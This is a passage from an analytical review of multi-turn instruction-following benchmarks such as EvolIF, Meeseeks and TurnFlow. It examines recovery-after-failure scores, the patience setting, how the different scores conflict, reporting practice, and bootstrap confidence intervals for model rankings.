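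The number of failed turns provides a check on these estimates. If a model fails again with probability f after each failure, its conversations at P = 3 contain 1 + 1/f + 1/f² failed turns on average. GPT-5 had 5.23, which implies a 38% chance of recovering, and Mistral-Large-3 had 3.95, which implies 22%. The two methods agree within a few points, but the figures are approximate because both methods assume that the chance of recovering stays constant and that every conversation ended when patience ran out. GPT-5's recovery rate was probably about 40% rather than 30%.

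The bias also changes with patience. The model with a true chance of 40% would average 23% at P = 2 and 28% at P = 3, even though its behavior is the same. Recovery scores from tests with different patience settings can therefore be compared only if the testers pool the turns.

### A better estimate from two-failure conversations

The first version of EvolIF allows a more direct estimate, because Jia and colleagues also report results at P = 2. At that setting, a correct turn must have followed every failed turn except the last two, so the totals are enough to count the recoveries.

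GPT-5 averaged 14.08 turns, of which 11.22 were correct. That leaves 2.86 failed turns per conversation. Two of them ended the conversation, so the other 0.86 were recoveries. The very last failure offered no chance to recover, which leaves 1.86 chances:

0.86 / 1.86 = 46%

For comparison, the endurance calculation at P = 1 put GPT-5's failure rate at about 12% per turn, so its chance of getting a turn right before its first failure was about 88%. The table repeats both calculations for all ten models in that version, which are also from 2025.

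| Model | Correct per turn before the first failure | Correct straight after a failure | Reported recovery at P = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 46% | 28.93% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82% | 39% | 28.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 28% | 20.02% |
| Kimi-K2 | 76% | 30% | 20.63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 34% | 20.10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 28% | 19.17% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 74% | 28% | 19.37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 35% | 20.89% |
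| Seed-1.6 | 71% | 32% | 19.09% |
| Mistral-Medium | 66% | 24% | 15.35% |

Every model did far worse after a failure, by 38 to 51 points. The ranking of the models is much less certain than this drop, because each model had only 66 to 93 chances to recover across its 50 conversations. A difference of ten points between two models could easily be due to chance.

The estimate assumes that every conversation ended because patience ran out. The results confirm this at P = 1, but there is no equivalent check at P = 2. If some conversations ran out of requests instead, fewer failures ended a conversation and more were followed by a correct answer. If that happened in five of GPT-5's 50 conversations, each ending on a correct turn, its chance of recovering would be 54%, still far below 88%.

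A second failure seems to make recovery even less likely. At P = 3, GPT-5 averaged 4.68 failed turns, 1.82 more than at P = 2. One of these extra turns is the third failure that ends the conversation, which leaves 0.82. Each recovery from two failures in a row takes two failed turns, so GPT-5 can have made at most 0.41 such recoveries per conversation. Each conversation also had one run of two failures from which GPT-5 didn't recover, so its chance of recovering after two failures was at most 0.41 out of 1.41, or 29%. This bound again depends on patience having ended every conversation, and is less secure because conversations at P = 3 are longer.

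### What counts as a recovery

In ordinary speech, to recover from a mistake is to put it right. In EvolIF it means meeting all the constraints on the next request, which is always a new one. Suppose a user has asked for a song that starts with "kids", and the model's song starts with another word. Several things can happen next:

- The user changes the topic, and the next reply is correct. This counts as a recovery, just as it restores patience, although the song is still wrong.
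- The user asks for 12 bullet points in the song. The model now starts with "kids" but writes only 11. This counts as a second failure, although the model corrected its mistake.
- The user drops the rule about "kids". The model can recover without changing anything about how it starts the song.

The user never points out a failure, so the model could notice one only by checking its own earlier reply against the request. A model may also recover because it finds the next request easier, and the score doesn't separate the two cases. Jia and colleagues equate high recovery with "strong self-correction abilities", but the score can't show that.

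They also argue that models with high recovery gain disproportionately from extra patience. They cite GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Maverick in partial credit, which grew from 5.01 at P = 1 to 11.90 at P = 3. But Llama-4-Maverick's partial credit grew slightly more in proportion, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 2.4 for GPT-5. Grok-4-Fast, which has one of the lowest recovery scores, gained least, by a factor of 2.1. Recovery seems to help a model use extra patience, but GPT-5's growing lead mostly reflects the lead it already had at P = 1.

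### Why one failure follows another

At least three things could make a failed turn more likely to come after another failed turn.

**The model can't meet one of the constraints.** A constraint usually stays in force for several turns. Most of the models tested in EvolIF can hardly ever use a keyword an exact number of times, so they will fail almost every turn on which that rule applies.

Requests become harder as constraints accumulate over the conversation, so failures become more common in later turns. A turn that follows a failure is therefore also likely to be a late turn with many constraints.

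**Earlier errors mislead the model.** Its wrong replies remain in the conversation, and it may copy their format or build on their content.

Only the third involves one failure causing another, and the first two can produce a large gap without the third. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly in easy stretches of a conversation and a 30% chance in hard ones, with equally many turns of each, and its earlier replies have no effect. Seven out of eight failures then fall in hard stretches. If the stretches are long, the next turn is usually just as hard, so the model gets 75% of turns right after a correct turn but only 37.5% after a failed one. The drop from 88% to 46% for GPT-5 therefore doesn't prove that its errors caused later ones.

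Three experiments would help to separate the causes. Each starts from a turn that the model failed after an earlier failure.

| Experiment | A constraint the model can't meet | Too many constraints | Misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same thing in a new conversation, stating every constraint | Still fails | Still fails | Passes |
| Keep the conversation but replace the wrong replies with correct ones | Still fails | Still fails | Passes |
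| Keep the conversation but remove one constraint at a time | Passes once that constraint is gone | Improves with each removal | Little change |

If a model handles the request correctly in a new conversation but still fails after testers correct its earlier replies, the length of the conversation is the likely problem. EvolIF's scripts suit these experiments because the requests don't depend on the replies. Testers could also run each script many times and compare the runs one turn at a time. If a model gets turn 9 right less often in the runs where it failed turn 8, the difficulty of the request can't be the reason, since the request is the same in every run.

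Chen and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on *TurnFlow*, their benchmark with a live simulated user. They took conversations that a model consistently failed, put all the user's facts, constraints and final question into one message, and asked again. As a control, they did the same with conversations the model consistently passed.

| Type of scenario | Failures that now passed | Passes that still passed |
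|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of several changing constraints | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining constraints from different turns | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| A firm rule that overrides a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| A plan that grows beyond the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| A plan that the user should no longer pursue | 1.6% | 13.6% |

The first type is the closest to EvolIF. Most of those failures disappeared when the model saw everything at once, so it was able to meet the constraints. In the last type, putting everything in one message made the model fail even where it had passed before, so we learn little from the experiment about what went wrong in the conversation. *TurnFlow* also has few constraints as hard for models as exact keyword counts, so inability to meet the constraints may explain more of the failures in EvolIF than in *TurnFlow*.

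A single message removes the model's wrong replies, but it also shortens the text and brings the constraints together, so it can't separate the effect of misleading errors from the difficulty of a long conversation. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer. They gave a model that had failed a scenario the whole earlier conversation of a model that had passed it, and asked only for the final reply. The model that had failed then passed in 62.5% of cases. When they gave a successful model the earlier conversation of one that had failed, it failed in 60.4% of cases. When they gave a model its own conversation from an earlier run, the result never changed.

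Part of this effect came from the user's messages, which alone changed the result in 45.8% and 54.2% of cases. Including the other model's replies therefore added about 17 points in one direction and six in the other. This suggests that earlier replies influence later success, but less than the full swap seems to show.

Other evidence also suggests that a model's earlier errors can mislead it. Kwan and colleagues traced nearly half of the badly degraded replies they examined to mistakes earlier in the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues likewise attribute much of the trouble models have when users reveal a task in pieces to early guesses. But both studied conversations where later answers build on earlier ones. EvolIF's user often changes topic, after which an old mistake should do less harm.

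### When the user explains what is wrong

A test of correction has to let the model try the same task again. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Meeseeks benchmark, which gives the model up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, the model receives a list of the requirements it missed, with reasons, and has to answer the original question again. For example, if a user asks for a 400-word story containing three given words, and the model writes 410 words and leaves out one of the three, "wolf", the feedback lists both errors.

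The benchmark has more than 700 tasks in Chinese. Another language model does most of the grading and writes the feedback, while programs check things like word counts. The results matched human judgements in 98.4% of cases. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models from early 2025 or before. The table shows seven of them and the share of their replies that met every requirement. The last two columns show what share of the remaining failures disappeared after each round of feedback.

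| Model | 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt | Fixed after 1st feedback | Fixed after 2nd feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 36% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 33% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6% | 48.5% | 54.7% | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | 20% | 14% |
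| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 12% | 7% |

Even with an exact list of their mistakes, these models fixed only 12% to 36% of their failed replies at the next attempt. All 11 models fixed a smaller share after the second round of feedback than after the first. This would be expected if some requirements were beyond them, because they would fix the easier failures first. Word counts and rules about mixing languages, such as using equal amounts of Chinese and English, were still among the weakest areas at the third attempt.

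Wang and colleagues write that most models improved by over 50 percentage points between the first and third attempts, but the largest gain in their results is 30 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They probably mean a relative increase of 50%, which seven of the 11 models achieved.

Feedback also narrowed the gap between models that reason at length before replying and models that don't. Thinking mode gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a lead of 12 points at the first attempt but less than four at the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback partly replaces the model's own reasoning. That is plausible for requirements the model had overlooked, since a list of missed requirements is much like the checklist a reasoning model writes for itself.

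These figures don't show that feedback makes recovery less likely, even though GPT-5 recovered more often without it in EvolIF (about 46% of the time). Meeseeks repeats a request that the model has just failed, while EvolIF's next request may be easier, and GPT-5 is also a newer model. To isolate the effect of feedback, a test would need to give the same model the same request again with and without feedback.

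### When the user only expresses doubt

People often challenge an answer without knowing whether it's wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) studied this with 2,511 school-type mathematics questions that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, for instance because a number is missing. After the model's first answer, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its specific answer was correct, or deliberately misled it by asking whether the answer shouldn't be 36.

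The table shows what happened on the questions with an answer. The ranges cover the three ways of asking.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 12–24% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
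| Mistral-7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62% |

DeepSeek corrected far more of its wrong answers than GPT-4o, but it also gave up many right ones. The net effect depends on how often the first answer is right. If a is that share, then:

Accuracy after the challenge = a × share of right answers kept + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected

Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" would reduce its accuracy from 95% to about 57%. An appendix to the study gives an average of 37% over the three ways of asking, which doesn't fit these rates and is probably an error. On the questions without an answer, DeepSeek was right only 18% of the time at first, so the same tendency to change its answer when challenged helped, raising accuracy to 54%.

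DeepSeek would rank first on recovery score alone for the questions with an answer, ahead of much more dependable models. Tests of correction therefore also need to report how often a model keeps a correct answer when challenged. The correction percentages should be read with some caution because the best models made few mistakes to correct. Claude's are based on only about 50 wrong answers.

Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that each model is unreliable in its own way, so users can't expect all models to respond similarly to doubt. That seems right for these five models, but the type of feedback also matters. Unlike the feedback in Meeseeks, "Are you sure?" contains no information about what is wrong, so the model has to find the mistake before it can correct it.

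### Finding the mistake and repairing it

In a long conversation, a mistake may go unnoticed for several turns. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m. It then asks about price and airline and proposes a morning flight, which the user rejects. The assistant can tell from the rejection that something went wrong, but not whether the problem was the time, the price or the airline.

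Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a method for locating such mistakes. It keeps a list of everything the user might want and considers, for each possibility, which of the assistant's earlier interpretations would have to be wrong. If b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, the probability that interpretation i is wrong is:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every x that interpretation i rules out

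If evening flights have a combined probability of two-thirds after the rejection, the interpretation "before 6 p.m." has a two-thirds chance of being wrong. The method discards the interpretation, asks the user to confirm it, or leaves it alone, depending on how high that probability is.

Morosini and colleagues measured recovery by counting the extra questions, confirmations and wrong guesses that the assistant needed after its first wrong guess. The main task was a game of Twenty Questions, in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to identify an animal, food, object or place.

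| What the assistant did after a wrong guess | Average extra interactions |
|---|---|
| Started again | 41.8 |
| Checked its interpretations with the user, earliest first | 21.8 |
| Checked them, latest first | 20.2 |
| Checked the most suspicious first, using the new method | 12.0 |
| Checked or discarded them, depending on the probability | 8.1 |

This measure distinguishes a recovery that takes one question from one that takes 20, which is much worse for the user. A simple rate of eventual success counts them the same. EvolIF's score goes to the other extreme by giving full credit only for an immediate recovery. Testers could report both the share of failures from which a model eventually recovers and the average number of failed turns before it does.

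Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own mistakes. When Morosini and colleagues asked it to rank its earlier interpretations by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took considerably longer than with the new method, which cut the average cost by 41.1%. They suggest that whatever made the model misread an answer also makes it misjudge that reading later. The result concerns one small model, and the method has a complete list of possible targets, which few real conversations provide.

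Newer models don't seem to gain much from being asked to check themselves either. When Chen and colleagues had models review and correct their replies on 200 *TurnFlow* scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate rose by 4.7%, but the gain over all the models tested was at most 0.6%. Morosini and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often correct an error once they know where it is. These findings make it unlikely that EvolIF's recovery score mainly reflects models noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

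Starting again isn't always as slow as it was in Twenty Questions, where the assistant had to ask everything again and could make new mistakes. Morosini and colleagues also tested conversations about practical requests, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city. There, starting again took 3.17 extra interactions on average, slightly fewer than checking the earlier interpretations in order and not many more than the new method's 2.63. When a request has only a few details, a user may lose very little by opening a new chat and stating them again.

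## How the scores pull against each other

Endurance, stability, reliability and recovery all come from the same string of correct and failed turns, but they can disagree about which of two models is better. Here again are the two invented records from the patience rule, with 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a failed one:

Record A: 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0

Record B: 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0

The table compares them on every score at P = 3. As before, partial credit assumes that each turn has four constraints and that each failed reply meets three of them.

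| Score | Record A | Record B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns survived | 12 | 9 | A |
| Partial credit | 10.5 | 8.25 | A |
| Recovery | 40% | 0% | A |
| Correct turns | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| Longest correct run (stability) | 3 | 6 | B |
| Share of correct turns (reliability, ISR) | 50% | 67% | B |
| Share of constraints met (CSR) | 87.5% | 91.7% | B |

A tester could truthfully advertise either model as the better one by choosing the right row.

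### Which user would prefer which model

The choice depends partly on whether anyone checks the replies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that assist a person, who approves each result before it takes effect, from systems that act alone. In its example, an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, but nobody can predict which ones it will fail. That agent may still help someone who checks its work, but be too risky to leave unsupervised.

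A company that sends replies straight to its customers would prefer B. If these records were typical, the company could avoid sending any bad replies by ending every conversation after six turns with B, but it would have to stop after two with A.

A person who reads every reply and can discard bad ones might prefer A, because A is still producing something usable at turn 9, by which point B has failed three times in a row. This matters most when starting again takes a lot of work, for instance because the user has built up a long list of requirements.

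The case for A is weaker than its scores suggest, though. At every point up to turn 9, B has given at least as many correct replies as A, and at turn 9 each has given six. A then fails three more times. Although A lasts longer and recovers twice, it gives the user no more correct replies than B, and six wrong ones to catch instead of three. A user who can easily open a new chat is better off choosing B and leaving at the first mistake.

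### The same records at lower patience

Which model lasts longer also depends on the patience level the tester chooses. The table shows both records, cut off where each level of patience would have run out.

| | A, P = 1 | A, P = 2 | A, P = 3 | B, P = 1 | B, P = 2 | B, P = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns survived | 3 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Correct turns | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Longest correct run | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
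| Reliability | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Recovery | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.40 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

B lasts more than twice as long as A at P = 1, the two last equally long at P = 2, and A lasts longer at P = 3, even though neither model's behavior changes.

Extra patience lengthens both conversations and lowers both reliability scores. The same happens with real models. In the first version of EvolIF, Jia and colleagues report turns survived and correct turns at all three patience levels. Dividing correct turns by turns survived gives GPT-5 an ISR of 88% at P = 1, 80% at P = 2 and 75% at P = 3. For the ten models in that version, all from 2025, ISR fell by 13 to 19 percentage points between P = 1 and P = 3.

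The turns added by raising the patience budget P are less accurate than the ones before them. Going from P = 1 to P = 3 gave GPT-5 another 10.5 turns per conversation, of which 65% were correct, and Llama-4-Maverick another 5.5, of which 43% were correct. Raising P therefore lengthens conversations but lowers overall accuracy, so a tester can make either score look better through the choice of P.

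At P = 1, the scores can't disagree at all. Every conversation that the rule stops is an unbroken run of correct turns followed by one failure, so its length N determines everything else:

- Correct turns = N − 1
- Longest run = N − 1
- Reliability = (N − 1) / N
- Recovery is undefined

The four qualities separate only when P is above 1, because only then can a model fail and carry on.

### Which columns repeat each other

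The main results table in the ACL version has eight columns, but two can be calculated from the others. ISR is correct turns divided by length, and CSR is partial credit divided by length. For all ten models, these ratios match the published percentages to within 0.05 points, a difference that rounding would produce.

The overlap between the scores helps in finding mistakes. Jia and colleagues give Mistral-Large-3's partial credit at P = 3 as 5.37 in the main table and 5.45 in the table on patience. Its CSR of 68.34% times its 7.86 turns gives 5.37, so the main table is evidently right. The 5.45 matches the score of an older model, Mistral-Medium, in the paper's first version, and may be left over from there. In that version, Jia and colleagues also mistakenly write that 3.11 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 14.78 turns contained an error, but only 10.02 were correct, which leaves 4.76.

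The remaining six columns mostly rank the models in the same order. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and MiniMax-M2 come first, second and third in every column. All ten models rank in the same order on reliability as on raw length. Leaving recovery aside, the columns differ only in the order of Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast, the order of Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Large-3, and a tie between Kimi-K2 and Grok-4-Fast on the longest run.

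Recovery is the exception: Llama-4-Maverick is ninth on length but sixth on recovery, and DeepSeek-V3.2 drops from seventh to ninth. So the conflict between records A and B does occur, but it is fairly rare among these models because their overall abilities differ so much that the best ones lead on nearly every metric. It matters more when choosing between two models of similar strength.

### Does patience favor models that recover well?

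In principle, extra patience should help most the models that recover well, as Jia and colleagues argue. Take two invented models whose chance of getting a turn right depends only on the turn before:

- The careful model gets 90% of turns right at the start and after a correct turn, but only 20% after a failed one.
- The resilient model gets 75% right at the start and after a correct turn, and 50% after a failed one.

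These are the correct turns each would average per conversation:

| Patience | Careful model | Resilient model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 31.0 |

The careful model's opening run averages 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 correct turns. With P = 3, the conversation ends if the model fails twice more after a first failure, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The model therefore has 1 / 0.64, or 1.56, runs of failures on average and recovers from 0.56 of them. Each recovery starts a new run averaging 10 correct turns, so recoveries add 5.6 correct turns on average. The resilient model's opening run averages only 3 correct turns, but it recovers three times on average and gains an average of 4 correct turns each time.

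At P = 3, the careful and resilient models score nearly the same on correct turns. A tester with less patience would prefer the careful model by a wide margin, and one with more patience would prefer the resilient model. Recovery is the reason the second column grows so much faster, though it doesn't explain the whole difference.

The evidence from real models is less clear. This is the partial credit that ten models from 2025 earned in the ACL version, using the corrected figure for Mistral-Large-3:

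| Model | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 3 | Gain from 1 to 3 | Multiplied by | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 11.19 | 17.11 | 10.08 | 2.4 | 29.09% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.40 | 9.16 | 14.11 | 8.71 | 2.6 | 27.50% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 9.19 | 5.43 | 2.4 | 24.29% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 7.82 | 4.36 | 2.3 | 19.52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.17 | 5.36 | 7.66 | 4.49 | 2.4 | 21.15% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 3.53 | 5.20 | 7.29 | 3.76 | 2.1 | 16.01% |
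| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.82 | 4.50 | 6.32 | 3.50 | 2.2 | 15.87% |
| Seed-1.6 | 2.60 | 4.20 | 5.78 | 3.18 | 2.2 | 15.90% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.02 | 3.65 | 5.21 | 3.19 | 2.6 | 19.05% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 2.33 | 3.91 | 5.37 | 3.04 | 2.3 | 15.79% |

GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Maverick, the example Jia and colleagues chose, widened because GPT-5 started ahead, not because it recovered better. Multiplying both scores by 2.4 would have widened the lead to about 12 points, slightly more than the actual lead.

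Grok-4-Fast is a better example. At P = 1 it ranked fourth, just ahead of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, but it fell behind both at P = 2 and further behind at P = 3. This is the only change of order in the table. Grok-4-Fast also had the lowest recovery score of the three. A likely cause is the exact keyword count, a constraint it almost never met, so another chance was of little use once that constraint was in force.

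Across all ten models, the correlation between recovery and the growth factor is about 0.7. Some correlation is expected, since a conversation can continue long past its first failure only if the model recovers. But on the first version of EvolIF, the correlation is about zero. Mistral-Medium had the lowest recovery score there, 15.35%, but its growth factor of 2.5 was higher than the 2.2 of GPT-5, which had a recovery score of 28.93%.

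The biggest changes in ranking in the first version don't fit the claim either. GPT-4.1 rose from eighth on length at P = 1 to fifth at P = 3, and Llama-4-Maverick fell from joint fourth to eighth, although their recovery scores were within a point of each other. With only 50 conversations, chance may explain much of this. The claim is probably true when other things are equal, as in the invented example, but they seldom were among these models. How much harder the later requests were for each model may have mattered as much as recovery.

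### Reliability as an overall score

Jia and colleagues recommend reliability as a comprehensive score, and their main example again compares Qwen3-235B with Grok-4-Fast. The two models are almost equal on CSR (76.43% and 76.58%) and ISR (57.88% and 57.77%), but Grok-4-Fast's recovery score is about five points lower. Jia and colleagues write that reliability captures this weakness, because Grok-4-Fast scores 1.44 points lower on it.

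This interpretation puts too much weight on a small gap. Reliability ignores the order of turns, so it reflects recovery only indirectly, when a model that doesn't recover has more conversations that collapse early with few correct turns. The effect can also go the other way, as in records A and B, where the one that never recovers has the higher reliability. The score also doesn't show that Grok-4-Fast had the longer unbroken run, 4.13 turns against 3.97.

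Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 show more clearly that the more reliable model isn't always better at recovery. Llama-4-Maverick has the higher recovery score, 19.05% against 15.87%, but the lower reliability, 39.37% against 44.42%. DeepSeek-V3.2 still deserves its higher place for most purposes, because it also gives more correct replies and has longer unbroken runs.

### One number or a profile

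There is a good case for reporting a single overall score. A buyer eventually has to choose one model, and a table of eight scores lets every company point to one where its model wins. Choosing a single score in advance prevents that. When the parts of a test rank models the same way, combining them also loses little information.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) illustrates when this holds, using college-level questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. In biology, models with better overall scores also did better in every subfield, with one exception. In physics, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 24.5% overall but 56.5% in quantum mechanics, where the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.8%. EvolIF's top three are like the biology results, because every column ranks them in the same order. Qwen3-235B and Grok-4-Fast are more like the physics results.

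The case for a profile is strongest when models have similar overall scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar overall accuracy on English questions. The median difference was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points by subject. Some of that increase must be noise, since each subject has fewer questions than the whole test. But a profile can also reveal real differences. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites two AI agent designs with similar success rates on single requests. Over turns 2 to 5, one took 4.2 times as long as the other because it could reuse less of its earlier work.

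The best model on one kind of constraint may not be the best on another. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest of 14 models on constraints that a program can check, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest on broader requirements such as tone and audience. Averaging the two scores would produce a single winner but hide the reason to choose either model.

Averages can also hide failure. The students studied by Ojewale and colleagues rated their ChatGPT conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, even though nearly a quarter of the conversations had failed.

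Testers who want one number must decide how to combine the parts, and multiplying them can give the same score to models with different weaknesses. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) uses a score for conversational games that takes the share of games a model plays without breaking off and multiplies it by the quality of its play in those games. A model that plays 80% of games at a quality of 50 and one that plays 50% at a quality of 80 both get 40, although the first needs to play better and the second needs to follow the rules of the game. EvolIF's count of correct turns is also a product, of length and ISR, so 12 turns at 50% for record A and 9 turns at 67% for record B both give 6.

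Rabanser and colleagues average three aspects of an agent's reliability into one score, with equal weights, but leave safety out because an average would hide a rare disaster behind many harmless runs. They also advise users to look at the individual measures relevant to their purpose. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise lists recovery as a separate dimension for systems that act on the outside world or keep memory, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task instead of only its result.

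For a patience-based test, two numbers would give most of the information in a full profile. The average opening run measures how long a model lasts before its first mistake, and the pooled recovery rate measures how often it gets the next turn right after a mistake. The careful and resilient models differ on these two measures. The opening run is the same at every level of patience, and the pooled recovery rate changes far less with patience than length does. Correct turns could then be the headline figure, as long as the tester states the patience level P beside it.

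### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret a claim that a model "lasted 19 turns" without knowing the rule that stopped the conversation. The table lists the minimum information a report needs and what the ACL version of EvolIF provides.

| What to state | Why it matters | In the ACL version |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Changes length, accuracy and sometimes the ranking | Yes, P = 3 |
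| The turn cap, and how many conversations reached it or ran out of requests | Those conversations have no known length | Curves run to turn 50, but no count |
| Pooled and per-conversation rates | The first describes replies, the second conversations | Both for correct turns, but only per conversation for recovery |
| The survival curve | Shows early collapses and late declines that an average hides | Yes, as a plot without exact figures |
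| Results at more than one level of patience | Shows whether the ranking depends on P | Partial credit only, at P = 1, 2 and 3 |

The last row is a step back from the first version, in which Jia and colleagues also gave turns survived and correct turns at each level. Readers need those two columns to work out how ISR falls with patience and to estimate recovery without the bias of the published score. Each rate should also have a confidence interval, as Xu and colleagues provide for both tasks and single constraints.

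Publishing the full pass/fail record would be better still. At P = 3, GPT-5's record in the ACL test is about 2,900 ones and zeros, which would fit on a page or two. Readers could then calculate every score except partial credit and CSR, at any patience up to 3.

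## How much the scores depend on wording, prompts and sample size

A lead of a point or two means little if a different set of conversations or a small change in the setup would reverse it. Jia and colleagues tested for this by varying the number of conversations, the system prompt and the wording of the requests. They ran these checks only on models from 2025.

### Sample size

Jia and colleagues recalculated reliability on 30, 60, 90 and 120 of the 150 conversations. The ten models' scores on 30 conversations correlated 98.08% with their scores on the full set, and the correlation was higher for the larger subsets. Jia and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is stable with as few as 30 conversations.

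The subsets are part of the full set, so they would agree with it to some extent anyway, but this overlap raises the correlation only slightly. Using the published averages to work out each model's score on the other 120 conversations still gives a correlation of about 97% between the 30 and the other 120. The correlation mostly reflects the wide gaps between the top three models and the other seven, which is a bigger problem than the overlap. Among those seven, the correlation is only about 78%.

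The scores themselves also move. GPT-5's reliability was 71.21% on 30 conversations, 68.42% on 120 and 66.40% on all 150. To lower the average that much, GPT-5 must have done badly on the 30 conversations outside the 120:

(150 × 66.40 − 120 × 68.42) / 30 = 58.32

Gemini-3-Pro averaged 58.61% on the same 30 conversations, so GPT-5 had no lead on them. The table shows the same calculation for successive batches of 30, assuming that each larger subset contains the smaller ones.

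| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62.0% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.6% | 47.9% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.8% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 47.5% |
| Seed-1.6 | 42.1% | 40.1% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 39.4% |
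| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.4% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 31.6% | 38.6% |

Mistral-Large-3 beat Seed-1.6 by 10 points in the third batch and lost to it by 11 in the fifth. Mistral-Large-3 ranked eighth of the ten models with 120 conversations and last with 150. Qwen3-235B was ahead of Kimi-K2 on all four subsets but behind it on the full set.

The standard deviation between batches is about 3.4 points for all ten models together. This gives a rough 95% margin of error of 7 points either way for a score based on 30 conversations, 5 points for 50 and 3 points for 150. Chance alone could therefore easily produce GPT-5's drop from 71.21% to 66.40%.

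The margin of error for the difference between two models on all 150 conversations is about 4 points. GPT-5's lead of 5.59 points over Gemini-3-Pro is probably real. Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B, Grok-4-Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all within about 4 points of one another, so their order is uncertain.

### How to calculate proper intervals

Jia and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. Anyone with the pass/fail records could calculate them by bootstrapping, which uses the existing conversations to imitate drawing new ones:

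1. Draw 150 conversations at random from the 150, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Suppose a test has five conversations, with 0%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% of turns correct. Reliability is the average, 54%. Drawing five conversations from this set with replacement might give 50%, 90%, 90%, 0% and 60%, which average 58%, and another draw might average less. The spread of these averages shows how much the score depends on which conversations are in the test.

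The same method works for every score. For a pooled rate such as ISR, the tester divides the total number of correct turns in each draw by the total number of turns in that draw. To compare two models, the tester uses the same drawn conversations for both and records the difference in their scores for each draw, so a draw with many hard scripts affects both models.

Drawing single turns instead of whole conversations would wrongly treat the turns as independent. If the roughly 2,900 turns in GPT-5's conversations were independent, the margin of error for its ISR would be only 1.6 points. The true margin is wider because EvolIF's failures come in runs, so ten turns from one conversation contain less information than ten turns from ten conversations.

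Second, shuffled turns no longer form a conversation that the patience rule could have produced. If a tester drew nine turns from record B (1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0), the result might be 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1. With P = 3, that conversation would have ended at turn 4, so its length, longest run and recovery score would be meaningless.

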